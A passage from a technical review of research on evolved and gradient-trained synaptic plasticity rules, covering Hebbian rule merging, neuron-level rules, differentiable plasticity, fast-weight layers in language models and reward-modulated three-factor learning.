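One way to make it harder for evolution to store weights in the rules is to allow fewer rules than connections. Pedersen and Risi (2021), in *Evolving and Merging Hebbian Learning Rules*, tried this with the same network and simulated robot, inspired by how small genomes are compared with brains. They began with one ABCD rule per connection. After 600 generations, they used k-means clustering to sort similar rules into 6,144 groups, and replaced each group with its average. They halved the number of rules again every 200 generations, until 384 rules controlled all 12,288 connections. The robots walked a little worse after each merger but soon recovered. They also kept evolving each intermediate set separately, for a total of 1,600 generations per set.

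Evolution used only the standard body. For the test, Pedersen and Risi shortened the lower part of the robot's legs from 0.4 units to one of five lengths between 0.39 and 0.35. They did this to each leg alone, to both front legs, and to one diagonal pair, giving 30 altered bodies. The table shows mean scores and standard deviations over five evolutionary runs.

| Network | Evolved numbers | Standard body | 30 altered bodies |
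| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed weights | 12,288 | 3,513 ± 221 | 2,095 ± 442 |
| Fixed weights, smaller network | 1,536 | 3,040 ± 170 | 923 ± 387 |
| Fixed weights, input noise 0.05 | 12,288 | 3,283 ± 213 | 2,172 ± 395 |
| Fixed weights, input noise 0.1 | 12,288 | 3,020 ± 126 | 2,256 ± 226 |
| Plastic, one rule per connection | 61,440 | 2,528 ± 52 | 2,173 ± 126 |
| Plastic, merged to 6,144 rules | 30,720 | 2,649 ± 13 | 2,259 ± 100 |
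| Plastic, merged to 3,072 rules | 15,360 | 2,631 ± 21 | 2,244 ± 123 |
| Plastic, merged to 1,536 rules | 7,680 | 2,631 ± 27 | 2,323 ± 90 |
| Plastic, merged to 768 rules | 3,840 | 2,580 ± 33 | 2,286 ± 157 |
| Plastic, merged to 384 rules | 1,920 | 2,516 ± 44 | 2,267 ± 186 |
| Plastic, 500 rules from the start | 2,500 | 2,185 ± 92 | 1,931 ± 90 |
| Plastic, no D or learning rate | 36,864 | 1,731 ± 158 | 1,462 ± 206 |

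The two columns of scores are not quite comparable. On the altered bodies, Pedersen and Risi counted only distance in the right direction, whereas the usual score also includes points for "staying alive". Some of the drop between the columns therefore comes from the change in scoring.

Merging the rules barely reduced the robots' performance on the standard body and seems to have improved it slightly on the altered ones, although the gains are about one standard deviation. The best result came from 1,536 rules, which was not the smallest set. The fixed-weight networks performed better on the standard body but much less consistently on the altered ones.

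The result that fits worst with the idea of lifetime learning comes from fixed-weight networks that evolved with random noise added to their sensor readings. With noise of 0.1, they averaged 2,256 on the altered bodies, within the range of the merged rule sets. (The paper says every merged set had a higher mean than any fixed-weight network, but the set with 3,072 rules scored 2,244.) These networks can't change during life, so a robot can cope with slightly shorter legs without learning anything. Plastic networks may be robust for a similar reason, since their random starts also force evolution to find a controller that tolerates errors.

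Pedersen and Risi reply that the amount of noise has to be right. With noise of 0.05, the results varied almost as much as with none, and the worst run was far worse than any run with merged rules. They also note that the outcome depends on the size of the changes they chose. They expected larger changes to favor the plastic networks and smaller ones to favor fixed weights.

### What 384 rules can still hold

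The 384 merged rules could encode the network's 12,288 weights almost as well as the original rules could. If evolution used only the drift term, each connection could still drift toward any of 384 different values, which is a fairly fine scale for a stored weight. The count of 1,920 evolved numbers leaves out the list of which connection follows which rule. Picking one rule out of 384 takes about 8.6 bits, so the list for the whole network needs about 105,000 bits, while the rules themselves need about 61,000 at 32 bits per number.

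The network with 500 rules from the start is a stricter test, because Pedersen and Risi assigned its rules to connections at random and never changed the assignment, so evolution could set only 2,500 numbers. This network walked less well than the merged ones, but its score fell only from 2,185 to 1,931 on the altered bodies. The small fixed-weight network, with 1,536 weights, fell from 3,040 to 923. This suggests that having few evolved numbers is not enough to make a network robust. Something about the plastic networks also contributes, whether it is the changing weights or the random starts.

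Pedersen and Risi also recorded the weight changes that their most widely shared rules produced during a lifetime. Some rules left their connections almost unchanged, and some nearly always pushed them in one direction, as constant drift would. Others made large changes in both directions, so two connections with the same rule could develop quite differently. The evolved networks seem to mix behavior that looks like storage with behavior that depends on activity.

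Their test of the constant term is harder to interpret because it removed both D and the learning rate. Performance fell sharply, and they concluded that walking requires the stability that constant terms provide. If D alone caused the fall, this would point toward drift, but losing the learning rate may also have contributed. Although A, B and C can in principle absorb the learning rate, a separate one changes how strongly the optimizer's random noise affects each weight change, which could make the search easier.

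The racing car results weakly suggest that D is not always necessary. Najarro and Risi compared five versions of the rule on that task, and only the version with A alone failed. A copy of their code's documentation on Ecosyste.ms lists six versions, three of them without D. If the five came from this list, at least one rule with A, B and C but no D drove the car successfully. However, where the sending neuron's activity is steady, B·o_i is also constant, so B can replace D.

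### Searching for shared rules directly

In *Testing the Genomic Bottleneck Hypothesis in Hebbian Meta-Learning*, Palm, Najarro and Risi (2020) suspected that the original networks had learned "very specific dynamics for each synapse" rather than general rules. They first repeated the original experiments with new code and got good results on both tasks. They then evolved controllers on four versions of the walking robot: intact, with a damaged left front leg, with a damaged right front leg, and with longer rear legs. They tested the controllers on a robot with front legs 50% longer than normal.

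They compared the plastic network with a fixed-weight network and an LSTM, a type of recurrent network. On the four familiar bodies, the fixed-weight network walked an average of 1,368 units, the LSTM 1,129 and the plastic network 938. On the unfamiliar body the order reversed, with 364 for the plastic network, 314 for the LSTM and 202 for the fixed-weight network. The standard deviations over 100 walks were between 115 and 174, so the 50-unit gap between the plastic network and the LSTM is weak evidence of a real difference. In the racing task, all three networks also handled the condition left out of training.

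This is useful support for the 2020 result because it involves a different kind of change from the mirrored leg damage. The LSTM's score also suggests that much of the advantage on an unfamiliar body may come from having some kind of memory. If so, the result is only weak evidence about whether the plastic network's rules store weights.

Palm and colleagues then tried to evolve a small set of shared rules directly. The optimizer had to find the rules together with the probability that each connection would follow each rule. With 384 rules, the number that Pedersen and Risi reached by merging, the robot moved only 2 units with its standard body. Lowering the learning rate did not help, nor did using only 16 rules or widening the range of initial rules. The probabilities stayed nearly equal, and their estimated gradients were about a hundred times smaller than those for the rules. A different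 method of adjusting the step sizes raised the distance to 555 units, still far below the 928 units that the network with separate rules reached.

The researchers explain the failure as a chicken-and-egg problem. The optimizer can't improve a rule until it's settled which connections will use it, and it can't choose a rule for a connection until the rules are useful. Merging avoids this because every connection has a working rule before it has to share one. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the difficulty of the search than about storage. Even if it had succeeded, it would not have excluded storage, because Palm and colleagues limited the number of rules but not the information needed to assign them to connections. With 384 rules, the assignment alone had more than 4.7 million adjustable parameters.

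### Rules attached to neurons

The argument against storage is stronger when the inherited rules, including their assignment to connections, are too small to describe the weights. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2022), in *Evolving Decomposed Plasticity Rules for Information-Bottlenecked Meta-Learning*, made the rules this small by attaching the evolved numbers to neurons. For each of the four coefficients, a neuron has one number for its role as a sender and another for its role as a receiver. A connection's coefficient is the sender's number multiplied by the receiver's. Their main network has 15 inputs and 64 recurrent neurons, with 5,056 plastic connections. Its rules take 828 numbers, whereas separate coefficients for every connection would take 20,224.

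Constant drift can't produce a useful controller here. If D is a product of one number for the sender and one for the receiver, drift gives every neuron the same list of incoming weights, scaled by its own factor. The network would then have only two signals, a weighted sum of its inputs and a weighted sum of its own recent activity. Any richer pattern of weights has to come from the terms that respond to activity, and so from experience.

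The task also can't be solved by storage alone. In each life, the agent enters a new random maze and sees only the nine squares around it. It gets 1 point for reaching the goal and loses 0.01 for each other step. It has three attempts at the same maze, and only the third counts toward selection. The inherited rules can't contain the route, because the maze did not exist when evolution set them. Unlike the walking robots, the agent receives its reward as an input, along with its last action.

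The table gives average scores on 2,048 new mazes. The plastic networks in it also compute a signal that scales their weight changes, a form of neuromodulation.

| Network | Evolved numbers | 9 × 9 mazes | 15 × 15 mazes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plastic, separate rule per connection | 20,743 | 0.762 | 0.248 |
| Plastic, merged rules | 1,347 | 0.743 | 0.204 |
| Plastic, neuron-level rules | 1,347 | 0.782 | 0.271 |
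| LSTM | 20,805 | 0.798 | 0.275 |
| Fixed weights, no memory | 5,125 | −0.933 | −1.751 |

With about a fifteenth as many evolved parameters, the neuron-level rules matched or slightly beat separate rules. They also kept more of their advantage in mazes that were larger, more open or more crowded than those used in evolution. In those mazes they did substantially better than the LSTM, while plastic networks with a separate rule for each connection did poorly. Wang and colleagues conclude that the better transfer comes from the small number of evolved parameters, not from plasticity itself. This fits the suspicion that separate rules tend to encode solutions to the conditions in which they evolved.

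They also mapped the network's state in two dimensions. The weights slowly moved apart from one maze to another, while the neurons' activity fluctuated quickly within one region. They infer that the weights hold long-term information about the maze and the activity holds recent events. One would expect this pattern if the network were learning, rather than returning to one steady state. Such maps can distort distances, but the scores also suggest learning. When the researchers evolved the network for lives of eight attempts, its best average score in the larger mazes was 0.407, compared with 0.322 for the LSTM, and the network was still improving at the eighth attempt.

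A rule can also be too simple to learn much during life, in which case evolution has to put more into the weights at birth. One variant changed weights only according to a running average of the two neurons' joint activity. In the larger mazes, it scored −0.829 when it started from scratch and 0.234 when it started with inherited weights.

### One formula for every connection

Some researchers go further and use the same rule throughout the network. In *Evolving Plasticity for Autonomous Learning under Changing Environmental Conditions* (2019), a rule is a table with eight entries, one for each combination of the two connected neurons' activity and a modulatory signal. Each entry determines whether the connection strengthens, weakens or stays the same, so there are 3⁸, or 6,561, possible tables. The evolved rule consists only of this table and a learning rate, so it can't single out a particular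 connection.

Jordan, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *Evolving interpretable plasticity for spiking networks*, evolved the plasticity rule's formula itself. Their program builds expressions from inputs and simple operations such as addition and multiplication, randomly changes them, and keeps those that work best. The networks consist of spiking neurons, which communicate in brief pulses as biological neurons do.

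In one experiment, a student neuron must learn to match a teacher neuron that receives the same input. Two of the evolutionary runs produced exactly the rule that neuroscientists had already derived by hand from gradient descent:

Δw = η(v − u)s

Here v is the teacher's electrical potential, u is the student's, and s is a smoothed record of the input's recent pulses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that s stays at 1, each potential equals the neuron's weight, and η is 0.5. If the teacher's weight is 3 and the student's starts at 1, the student's weight goes to 2, then 2.5, then 2.75. If the teacher's weight is −1 instead, the student's goes to 0, then −0.5, then −0.75. The final weight depends on the teacher, not the rule. Jordan and colleagues gave the teacher new weights in every experiment, so a rule that stored one set of weights would have failed. Several other runs found more complicated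 formulas that closely approximate the same rule.

The student neuron receives the size and direction of its error, which makes its task easier. Another of their experiments provides no feedback. A neuron receives random pulses in which one pattern keeps recurring, and it has to become sensitive to that pattern. The pattern differs from one experiment to the next, and evolution found several rules that let the neuron detect it. An agent can therefore learn without a reward or an error signal, so the walking robots' lack of a reward does not show that they only store weights.

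Perin, Anselmi and Deny (2026), in *A method to automatically discover symbolic local learning rules*, extended the search for readable formulas to networks with several layers. For each layer, the method lists simple products of nearby quantities, such as the weights, inputs and outputs of that layer and the next. An outer optimizer, which uses gradient descent instead of evolution, then finds how much each product should count. The resulting formula is the layer's own objective, and the layer's weights follow its gradient.

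In the main experiment, the networks classify handwritten digits from a single row of 28 pixels. The rules have 88 coefficients by the method's count of products, while the network has 784 weights. Each coefficient applies to a whole layer, so none can specify an individual weight. The researchers found the rules using the digits 0 to 4 and applied them to 128 newly initialized networks that had to learn the digits 5 to 9. These networks reached 67% accuracy, compared with 71% for ordinary backpropagation and 63% when backpropagation trained only the last two layers and left the first random. The rules also worked, with a small loss, on images of clothing.

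The right baseline is 63%, because the rules for the last two layers are given the correct labels and should learn without much help from the first layer. Against that baseline, the discovered rules recovered about half of what backpropagation gains by training the first layer. Setting the first layer to the data's principal components, the directions in which the images vary most, is simpler and did slightly better, at 68%.

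Perin and colleagues also applied the rules to a network with twice as many neurons in its first layer. A list of stored weights could not be loaded into a network of a different size, but the rules still partly worked, with lower performance and less stable training.

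## Training plasticity by gradient descent

Perin and colleagues used gradient descent to find one plasticity formula for a whole layer of connections. Miconi and colleagues had earlier written the formula themselves and used gradient descent to set each connection's fixed weight and how plastic it is. Their networks therefore start out able to do part of the task, unlike Najarro and Risi's walking robot.

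### A fixed weight and a trace

In differentiable plasticity, the strength of the connection from neuron i to neuron j at time t is

w_ij + α_ij·Hebb_ij(t)

Here w_ij is the fixed weight. Hebb_ij(t), the Hebbian trace, is a running record of how the two neurons have been active together, and α_ij, the plasticity coefficient, sets how much the trace contributes to the connection's strength. A connection is fixed if α = 0 and entirely plastic if w = 0. If α is negative, joint activity weakens the connection. Every trace starts each lifetime at zero, so it reflects only activity from that lifetime.

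Miconi and colleagues used two formulas for the trace. The simpler one is a decaying average:

Hebb(t+1) = (1 − η)·Hebb(t) + η·x_i·x_j

In this formula, x_i is the sender's activity, x_j is the receiver's activity one step later, and η is a learning rate that all connections share. The trace fades when the neurons are silent. With η = 0.01, about 37% of it remains after 100 silent steps. The alternative, Oja's rule, avoids this:

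Hebb(t+1) = Hebb(t) + η·x_j·(x_i − x_j·Hebb(t))

When the receiver's activity x_j is zero, the trace doesn't change, so a memory can last indefinitely. The subtracted term limits the trace's growth. If the sender's activity stayed at 0.8 and the receiver's at 0.5, for example, the trace would settle at 1.6, where the expression in brackets equals zero.

### How a gradient reaches the plasticity coefficient

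The coefficient α affects a neuron's output in two ways. It multiplies the current trace, and it also influenced the earlier outputs that went into that trace. In *Learning to learn with backpropagation of Hebbian plasticity*, Miconi (2016) worked out how to add up both effects over a whole lifetime.

An example with two neurons is enough to show the calculation. The sender's activity is always 1, w = 0.5, α = 1 and η = 0.5, and the example leaves out the tanh function and the one-step delay. The last two columns of the table show how fast each quantity changes as α increases.

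| Step | Trace | Output | Effect of α on the trace | Effect of α on the output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.125 | 0.625 |

At the first step the trace is zero, so α has no effect on the output. At the second step α has only a direct effect, changing the output by 0.25 per unit of α, which is the value of the trace. Half of that change then enters the trace, because η is 0.5, so the third output changes by 0.5 per unit of α directly and by another 0.125 through the trace. Raising α from 1 to 1.1 should therefore raise the final output by about 0.0625, and recalculating the three steps gives 0.064. In a larger network, α also changes the traces of all the other connections into the same neuron by changing that neuron's activity, and Miconi's formula includes those effects too.

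In this example, raising the fixed weight would increase the final output just as well. Plasticity becomes necessary when the right output differs from life to life. Suppose the experimenter holds the receiver at 1 in one life and at −1 in another while the sender is active. Later the sender is active alone, and the receiver has to reproduce the earlier value. With η = 0.5, the trace is 0.5 in the first life and −0.5 in the second. If w and α both start at zero, the output is zero in both lives. The errors in the two lives push w in opposite directions by the same amount, so w doesn't change. But both errors push α up, because the trace has the same sign as the missing output. With w = 0 and α = 2, the network gives the right answer in both lives. Gradient descent tends to put into w whatever is useful in every life, and to use α for whatever the network has to learn within a life.

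Miconi's early networks also showed that gradient descent can adjust how long a memory lasts. A network saw each of two random patterns once with its label, and then had to label them correctly. Halfway through a life of 20 steps, the labels swapped, and the network saw each new pairing once. Every trained network had negative plasticity coefficients on the connections from the patterns. When Miconi allowed only positive ones, the networks could still learn the first labels but not the swap. He explains that positive coefficients create a feedback loop in which a strong response strengthens the trace and the trace strengthens the response, so by the middle of the life one new example can't overturn the old association. With negative coefficients, the trace shrinks each time the network uses it, so it stays large enough to give the right label but small enough for a single example to reverse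 it.

### Recalling patterns and images

The first large test by Miconi and colleagues was a memory task. In each life, they showed the network five random patterns of 1,000 elements, each element either 1 or −1. They showed every pattern three times, for ten timesteps at a time, and then presented one of the patterns with half its elements set to zero, which the network had to fill in. The network had one neuron per element plus one that was always on. Every neuron was connected to every other, giving the network 2,004,002 trainable numbers. In all ten runs, the share of wrong elements fell below 1% within about 200 lives.

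Miconi and colleagues could not train a recurrent network or an LSTM without plasticity to do this task. They simplified it to two patterns of 50 elements, shown for three timesteps, and gave these networks 2,050 neurons. Even then, the ordinary recurrent network barely improved. The LSTM learned the simplified task imperfectly after about 500,000 lives, while a plastic network with only 51 neurons learned it within 2,000 lives.

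That 250-fold difference comes from a task that suits plastic networks. Miconi and colleagues chose binary pattern completion because researchers had known since the 1980s that the Hopfield network, a hand-designed network with Hebbian connections, can do it. The result shows that gradient descent can find this kind of solution by itself in a network with two million parameters, but it does not show that plastic networks learn hundreds of times faster in general.

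The second task used photographs, for which the standard Hopfield design is less suitable. The network saw three grayscale images of 1,024 pixels each, then one of them again with the top or bottom half blank, and had to restore the missing half. After training, it could do this with images it had never seen. A version whose connections all shared one trainable α had a higher error over ten runs, so the network benefited from a separate coefficient for each connection.

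After training, connections between neighboring pixels were strongly plastic, as one would expect, since neighboring pixels in photographs usually look alike. Each neuron also had strong negative coefficients on its connections from the pixels in its own half closest to the middle of the image, and positive ones on its connections from the pixels just across the middle. Miconi and colleagues suggest that this clears away activity left over from the previous image. If the pixels on either side of the middle disagree, the activity in the blank half is probably left over, and these connections would reduce it. If they agree, the two effects would cancel out. This mechanism relies on the blank area always being the top or bottom half. The network learns the content of the images during its life, but gradient descent has built the format of the test into the way it learns, and there is no obvious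 reason to expect it to cope as well with a missing left half.

### Characters and a maze

The third experiment used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets. In each episode, the network received one labeled example of each of five unfamiliar characters and then had to label a new drawing of one of them. Four convolutional layers turned each drawing into 64 numbers, and their weights stayed fixed during an episode. Only the connections from these 64 numbers to the five labels were plastic, which added 320 plasticity coefficients to a network with 111,426 parameters. After training on five million episodes, ten networks correctly labeled 98.3% of the test drawings, which came from 100 characters not used in training.

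Other methods with the same kind of image layers scored about as well. MAML, which trains starting weights that a few steps of gradient descent can adapt to a new task, reached 98.7%, and SNAIL, which adds a larger network on top, reached 99.07%. Most of the plastic network's skill is probably in its fixed layers. These layers have learned from other characters which differences in shape matter, so the plastic connections only have to link five sets of features to five labels.

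In the last experiment, an agent explored a maze of 9 by 9 squares for 250 timesteps. The layout never changed, but in each life the reward was on a different, invisible square. Reaching it earned the agent 10 points and moved it to a random place, and it had to find the reward again. The agent lost 0.1 points each time it tried to walk into a wall. It sensed the nine squares around it and the reward it had just received. Miconi and colleagues trained it with A2C, a reinforcement-learning method that estimates the gradient from the rewards following the agent's actions, so only the network has to be differentiable, not the maze.

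They ran the experiment 15 times for each of three kinds of network: those with separate plasticity coefficients, those with one shared coefficient, and those with no plasticity. The networks with separate coefficients earned clearly more reward than the other two kinds, which leveled off early. The maze layout never changed, so the fixed weights could encode how to get around it, and the agent only had to learn where the reward was. This is easier than the task Wang and colleagues gave their evolved agents, which entered a new maze in every life.

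### Inherited knowledge and a rule chosen in advance

Miconi and colleagues present this combination as an advantage. If the fixed weights hold everything that stays the same across lives, an agent has only a few details left to learn, and one experience may be enough. The walking robot in Najarro and Risi's experiment has to rebuild its whole controller in each life, so one can ask whether its rules simply encode a set of weights. A network with differentiable plasticity has fixed weights by design, and a good score may come from those weights alone. The evidence that the network also learns comes from tasks whose content is new in every life, such as random patterns or unfamiliar characters.

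The learning rule is much less flexible than Najarro and Risi's. They point out that the earlier method trains only how plastic each connection is, while theirs gives each connection its own rule. The decaying average depends only on the product of the two activities, much like an ABCD rule with only the A term. A rule with only that term failed in Najarro and Risi's racing task. It may be enough for Miconi and colleagues because the trained fixed weights provide what the other terms would otherwise have to build up, but the tasks are too different to be sure. Gradient descent can also only adjust the formula that the researchers wrote. Miconi and colleagues chose Oja's rule for the character task because it seemed to work better.

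Gradient descent also needs far more memory than an evolution strategy, which uses only the final score of each life. To propagate an error back through a life, the computer normally has to store the state of every connection at every step. In the task with 1,000-element patterns, the network has about a million traces and a life lasts about 200 steps, which makes about 200 million values to store. This soon becomes impractical with much larger networks or longer lives.

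### Fast weights in language models

Researchers have since reduced this burden by changing what controls the weight updates. In *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, Irie and Gershman (2025) count Miconi's networks among the early examples of fast weight programmers, an idea from the early 1990s. These systems have slow weights, which are learned in training, and fast weights, which change with each new input and last only for the current sequence. Irie and Gershman compare training the slow weights to evolution and the changes in the fast weights to learning in the brain.

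In a language model of this type, the slow weights turn each piece of text into a key k and a value v. The simplest rule adds v_j·k_i to the fast weight from neuron i to neuron j. When a similar key comes up later, the fast weights return the stored value. Irie and Gershman show that this is the same calculation as attention, which transformers use to look back over earlier text, but without the softmax step that sharpens the choice among stored items.

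Simple addition has a drawback. If the key is 1 and the value is 3, storing the pair once makes the weight 3, but storing it again makes it 6, and the network then returns the wrong value. Newer models use the delta rule instead:

Δw_ij = β(v_j − y_j)k_i

Here y_j is the value the fast weights currently return for the key, and β is a learning rate. With β = 1, the weight goes to 3 the first time and stays there the second time, because the error is then zero. Evolution rediscovered this rule in Chalmers's experiment.

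In these models, which have no separate α for each connection, the slow weights compute the keys, the values and often the learning rate from the input. Within a layer, none of these depends on the fast weights' latest output, so the computer can process a long text in chunks, computing many steps of each chunk in parallel, without storing the fast weights at every step. The networks of Miconi and colleagues cannot be computed this way, because each step depends on the activity that the plastic connections produced one step earlier.

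The change has allowed gradient descent to train plastic connections in very large models. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a language model with 2.8 trillion parameters built on a version of the delta rule called Kimi Delta Attention. According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, 69 of the 93 layers in its successor, K3.1 Pro, use this rule. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) explains that the rule first shrinks the fast weights, at a different rate for each dimension of the key, and then corrects the remaining error. This lets the model keep some stored information while clearing the rest. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz, 2026) also separates the strength of erasing from the strength of writing. At 1.3 billion parameters, this version did better overall than Kimi Delta Attention and several other rules.

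Fast weights are still less precise than ordinary attention at retrieving a particular item from a long text. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) notes that frontier models therefore combine them with some attention layers. The choice of rule also limits what training can achieve. Irie and Gershman report that models whose fast weights change only by addition and decay fail at tasks such as telling whether a sequence contains an odd number of ones, while models with the delta rule can do them.

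Each of these rules also has its own objective. The delta rule takes a step that reduces the squared difference between the value and what the fast weights return. Irie and Gershman connect this with "mesa-optimization", in which a trained model itself optimizes something internally. The inner objective here is only to store one key-value pair accurately, while the outer objective is to predict text. The researchers fixed the form of the inner objective when they chose the rule, and training determines which keys and values it applies to.

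Some later versions are closer to the 2018 design. *Backpropamine* (2020) and the ranking networks of Levine and colleagues add a trained signal that controls when plasticity occurs. Chaudhary (2025), in *Enabling Robust In-Context Memory and Rapid Task Adaptation in Transformers*, gave small transformers Hebbian connections with separate trainable rates. On the same kind of Omniglot task that Miconi and colleagues used, the transformers reached 24% accuracy with plasticity and 19% without it, where guessing gives 20%. But Chaudhary trained each network on only 500 episodes, compared with Miconi and colleagues' five million, so the experiment is weak evidence of what such connections could add to a transformer.

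### What each outer optimizer sets

The table lists what the outer optimizer determines in the main systems described so far. "Nothing" means that the researchers made the choice, the values were random or zero at birth, or the system has no such part.

| System | Learning rule | Starting or fixed weights | Wiring | Evaluation signal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Floreano and Urzelai, light-switching robot | One of four rules and a learning rate for each neuron | Nothing | Which neurons excite and which inhibit | Nothing |
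| Najarro and Risi, walking robot | Five coefficients for each connection | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Najarro and Risi, racing car | Five coefficients for each plastic connection | 1,362 image-filter weights | Nothing | Nothing |
| Wang and colleagues, maze agent | A few numbers for each neuron | Too few numbers to set the plastic weights individually | Nothing | How a signal scales the weight changes; the maze supplies the reward |
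| Perin and colleagues, digit classifier | Coefficients shared by a whole layer | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing; the researchers supply the labels |
| Miconi and colleagues | One plasticity coefficient for each plastic connection and a shared learning rate | All fixed weights | Nothing | Nothing; the maze supplies the reward |
| *Backpropamine* | How plastic each connection is | All fixed weights | Nothing | A signal that controls plasticity |
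| Levine and colleagues, ranking network | Plasticity coefficients, learning rate and decay | All fixed weights | Nothing | How feedback on right and wrong answers becomes a learning signal |
| Kimi Delta Attention | How to compute the learning rate and decay from the input | All slow weights | Nothing | The target value for each correction |

The wiring column is nearly empty because most of these researchers chose a standard layout and searched for numbers to put into it. The 2026 study that evolved its wiring with NEAT is an exception.

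Najarro and Risi's networks start from random weights, except that the car-racing network inherits its image filters, which make up about 1.5% of its 92,690 weights.

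## Reward signals and neuromodulation inside the learning rule

A purely Hebbian rule makes the same change whether the agent has just found food or driven into a wall. To make the outcome count, researchers multiply the change by a further signal, m:

Δw = η·m·o_i·o_j

In the basic three-factor rule, the change in a connection depends on the activities of the two neurons it joins and a third signal, m. A positive m strengthens the connection between neurons that were active together, so the agent becomes more likely to respond the same way next time. A negative m reverses the change and makes that response less likely. When m is zero, the connection stays the same. Brains control plasticity in a similar way with chemicals such as dopamine, a process called neuromodulation.

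The formula does not specify where m comes from. If m depends on outcomes, it can serve as the agent's evaluation signal, and whatever sets m then determines which outcomes the agent learns to bring about.

### How one connection sets what an agent seeks

In this invented example, a simulated animal encounters red and blue lights. Each light has its own sensor, which outputs 1 when the light is on, and its own connection to a motor neuron. The motor neuron outputs 1 if its input is positive, which makes the animal approach, and −1 if its input is negative, which makes it move away. Both connections start at a strength of 0.1, so at first the animal approaches either light. Its taste input is +1 when it reaches the red light and tastes sugar, −1 when it reaches the blue light and tastes something bitter, and 0 when it moves away and tastes nothing. The signal m equals this taste input times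 g, the strength of an inherited connection. The learning rate is 0.2.

| Inherited g | Light | Taste | m | Weight after one encounter | Weight after three | Learned behavior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| +1 | Red | +1 | +1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | Approaches |
| +1 | Blue | −1 | −1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | Avoids |
| −1 | Red | +1 | −1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | Avoids |
| −1 | Blue | −1 | +1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | Approaches |

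The two animals have the same sensors, starting weights and learning rate, and both learn from a single taste. Only the sign of g differs, which makes one animal seek sugar and the other bitter food. Neither inherits anything about red or blue. If sugar is nourishing, evolution will favor g = +1, and the animal will learn to approach whichever light comes with sugar.

In this example, once a weight turns negative, the animal avoids that light, so it tastes nothing there and never finds out whether the food has changed. This flaw matters in real experiments, so a practical learner needs some random exploration.

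Researchers have handled the link between outcomes and learning in four ways. They have left it out, computed m themselves, given the agent its reward as one more input for evolution to connect, or let the network compute m from everything it senses.

### Agents that never sense their reward

The learning rule in Najarro and Risi's walking robot has no m. Palm and colleagues point out that such an agent can't adapt if the reward changes during its life, because it never observes the reward. All the training and test tasks therefore have to reward the same thing. A damaged leg changes the robot's sensor readings, but if the experimenters began to reward walking backward, the readings would stay the same and the robot would keep walking forward.

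### Signals that the researchers compute

In *Evolving Plasticity for Autonomous Learning under Changing Environmental Conditions*, Anil Yaman and colleagues computed the missing signal, m, from their own list of which actions are desirable in each situation. It is +1 after a desirable action, −1 after an undesirable one and 0 otherwise. Their agent forages on a 100 by 100 grid with 50 green and 50 blue items. In "summer" it should collect green items and avoid blue ones, and in "winter" the reverse. The season changes every 5,000 steps, and a life lasts four seasons. The agent sees only the cells ahead and to either side, so it can detect a change of season only through m.

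Each life starts with random weights, which change according to the evolved table of eight entries, four for a positive m and four for a negative one. Yaman and colleagues ran evolution 30 times and kept the ten best rules from each run. Of these 300 rules, 164 had the same eight entries. This shared rule changes nothing after a reward. After a punishment, it weakens connections between neurons that were both active and strengthens connections from active neurons to silent ones. Suppose winter has just begun and the agent steps straight onto a green item. The connections that drove it straight ahead weaken, while those from the same active neurons to the silent "left" and "right" neurons strengthen. After a few such mistakes, the agent turns away from green.

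The table gives the average number of correct items collected per season minus the number of incorrect ones.

| Controller | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Hand-coded agent that knows the task from the start | 67 |
| Fixed network optimized in advance | 59 |
| Best evolved rule | 50 |
| Same rule without the strengthening | 42 |
| Basic three-factor rule, written by hand | 0.2 |

The fixed network's score presumably comes from separate networks for the two seasons, since one fixed network could not reverse its preference. The evolved rule did nearly as well, even though the mistakes it made while learning lowered its score. Networks using the basic three-factor rule, which strengthens connections after rewards and weakens them after punishments, collected about as many wrong items as right ones.

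Yaman and colleagues suggest that the design of the reward explains why the best rules leave the weights unchanged after a reward. An agent that has learned the task receives rewards almost constantly, so a rule that changes the weights after each one ends up damaging connections that already work. In a second task, where the agent had to catch prey and escape predators, the best rules changed weights after rewards as well. The best way to use m therefore depends on the task. Giannakakis, Khajehabdollahi and Levina (2024) studied this dependence in another foraging agent in *Network bottlenecks and task structure control the evolution of interpretable learning rules*.

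A common way to handle constant reward is to subtract its average. *Big Brains and Changing Environments* (2026), which evolves agents in worlds with one to four seasons, sets m to the current reward minus its running average. If rewards have averaged 0.5 and the agent receives 0.7, m is 0.2 and the weights change. Once the average has risen to 0.7, the same reward makes m zero, and learning stops until the reward differs from its average again.

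*Provably Sub-Linear Two-Timescale NeuroEvolution with Online Plasticity* uses the environment's reward directly as the third factor. It contrasts this with a 2003 study in which Stanley and colleagues concluded that evolving fixed recurrent networks works better than evolving local plasticity rules. The rules in that study responded only to the activity of the two connected neurons, so the result may be weak evidence about plasticity guided by reward.

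In all these experiments, evolution improves how the agent learns, but the researchers decide what it learns to do. Yaman and colleagues made green items good in summer. If they had chosen blue instead, the agent would have learned to collect blue items using the same evolved rule.

### Bees that had to evolve a use for nectar

An animal has to compute m itself. In *Evolution of Reinforcement Learning in Uncertain Environments*, Niv, Joel and colleagues (2002) gave simulated bumblebees a nectar sensor and let how they used it evolve. A bee makes 100 flights over a field of blue and yellow flowers, and its fitness is the average amount of nectar it collects per flight. Flowers of one color always hold 0.7 microliters. One in five flowers of the other color holds 1 microliter, and the rest are empty. The better color varies randomly between generations, and the two colors swap roles once during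 each bee's life, so an inborn preference for blue or yellow would not work for long.

A single neuron, P, steers the bee. P adds any nectar just received to a weighted sum of what the bee sees, including whether each color is growing or shrinking in its view. The bee tends to keep its heading when the total is high and to turn in a random direction when it is low. The visual connections change by the ABCD rule, and genes determine whether they can change at any time or only when another input is active. In all the successful runs, the bees learned only on landing, so the multiplier m is 1 at landing and 0 in flight, and information about the flower's quality enters the rule through P.

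When the bee lands, the chosen color disappears from its view, so the input for that color's change reads −1. With R for the nectar and W for the color's weight, P equals R − W. Putting these values into the ABCD rule gives

ΔW = η[(C − A)(R − W) + D − B]

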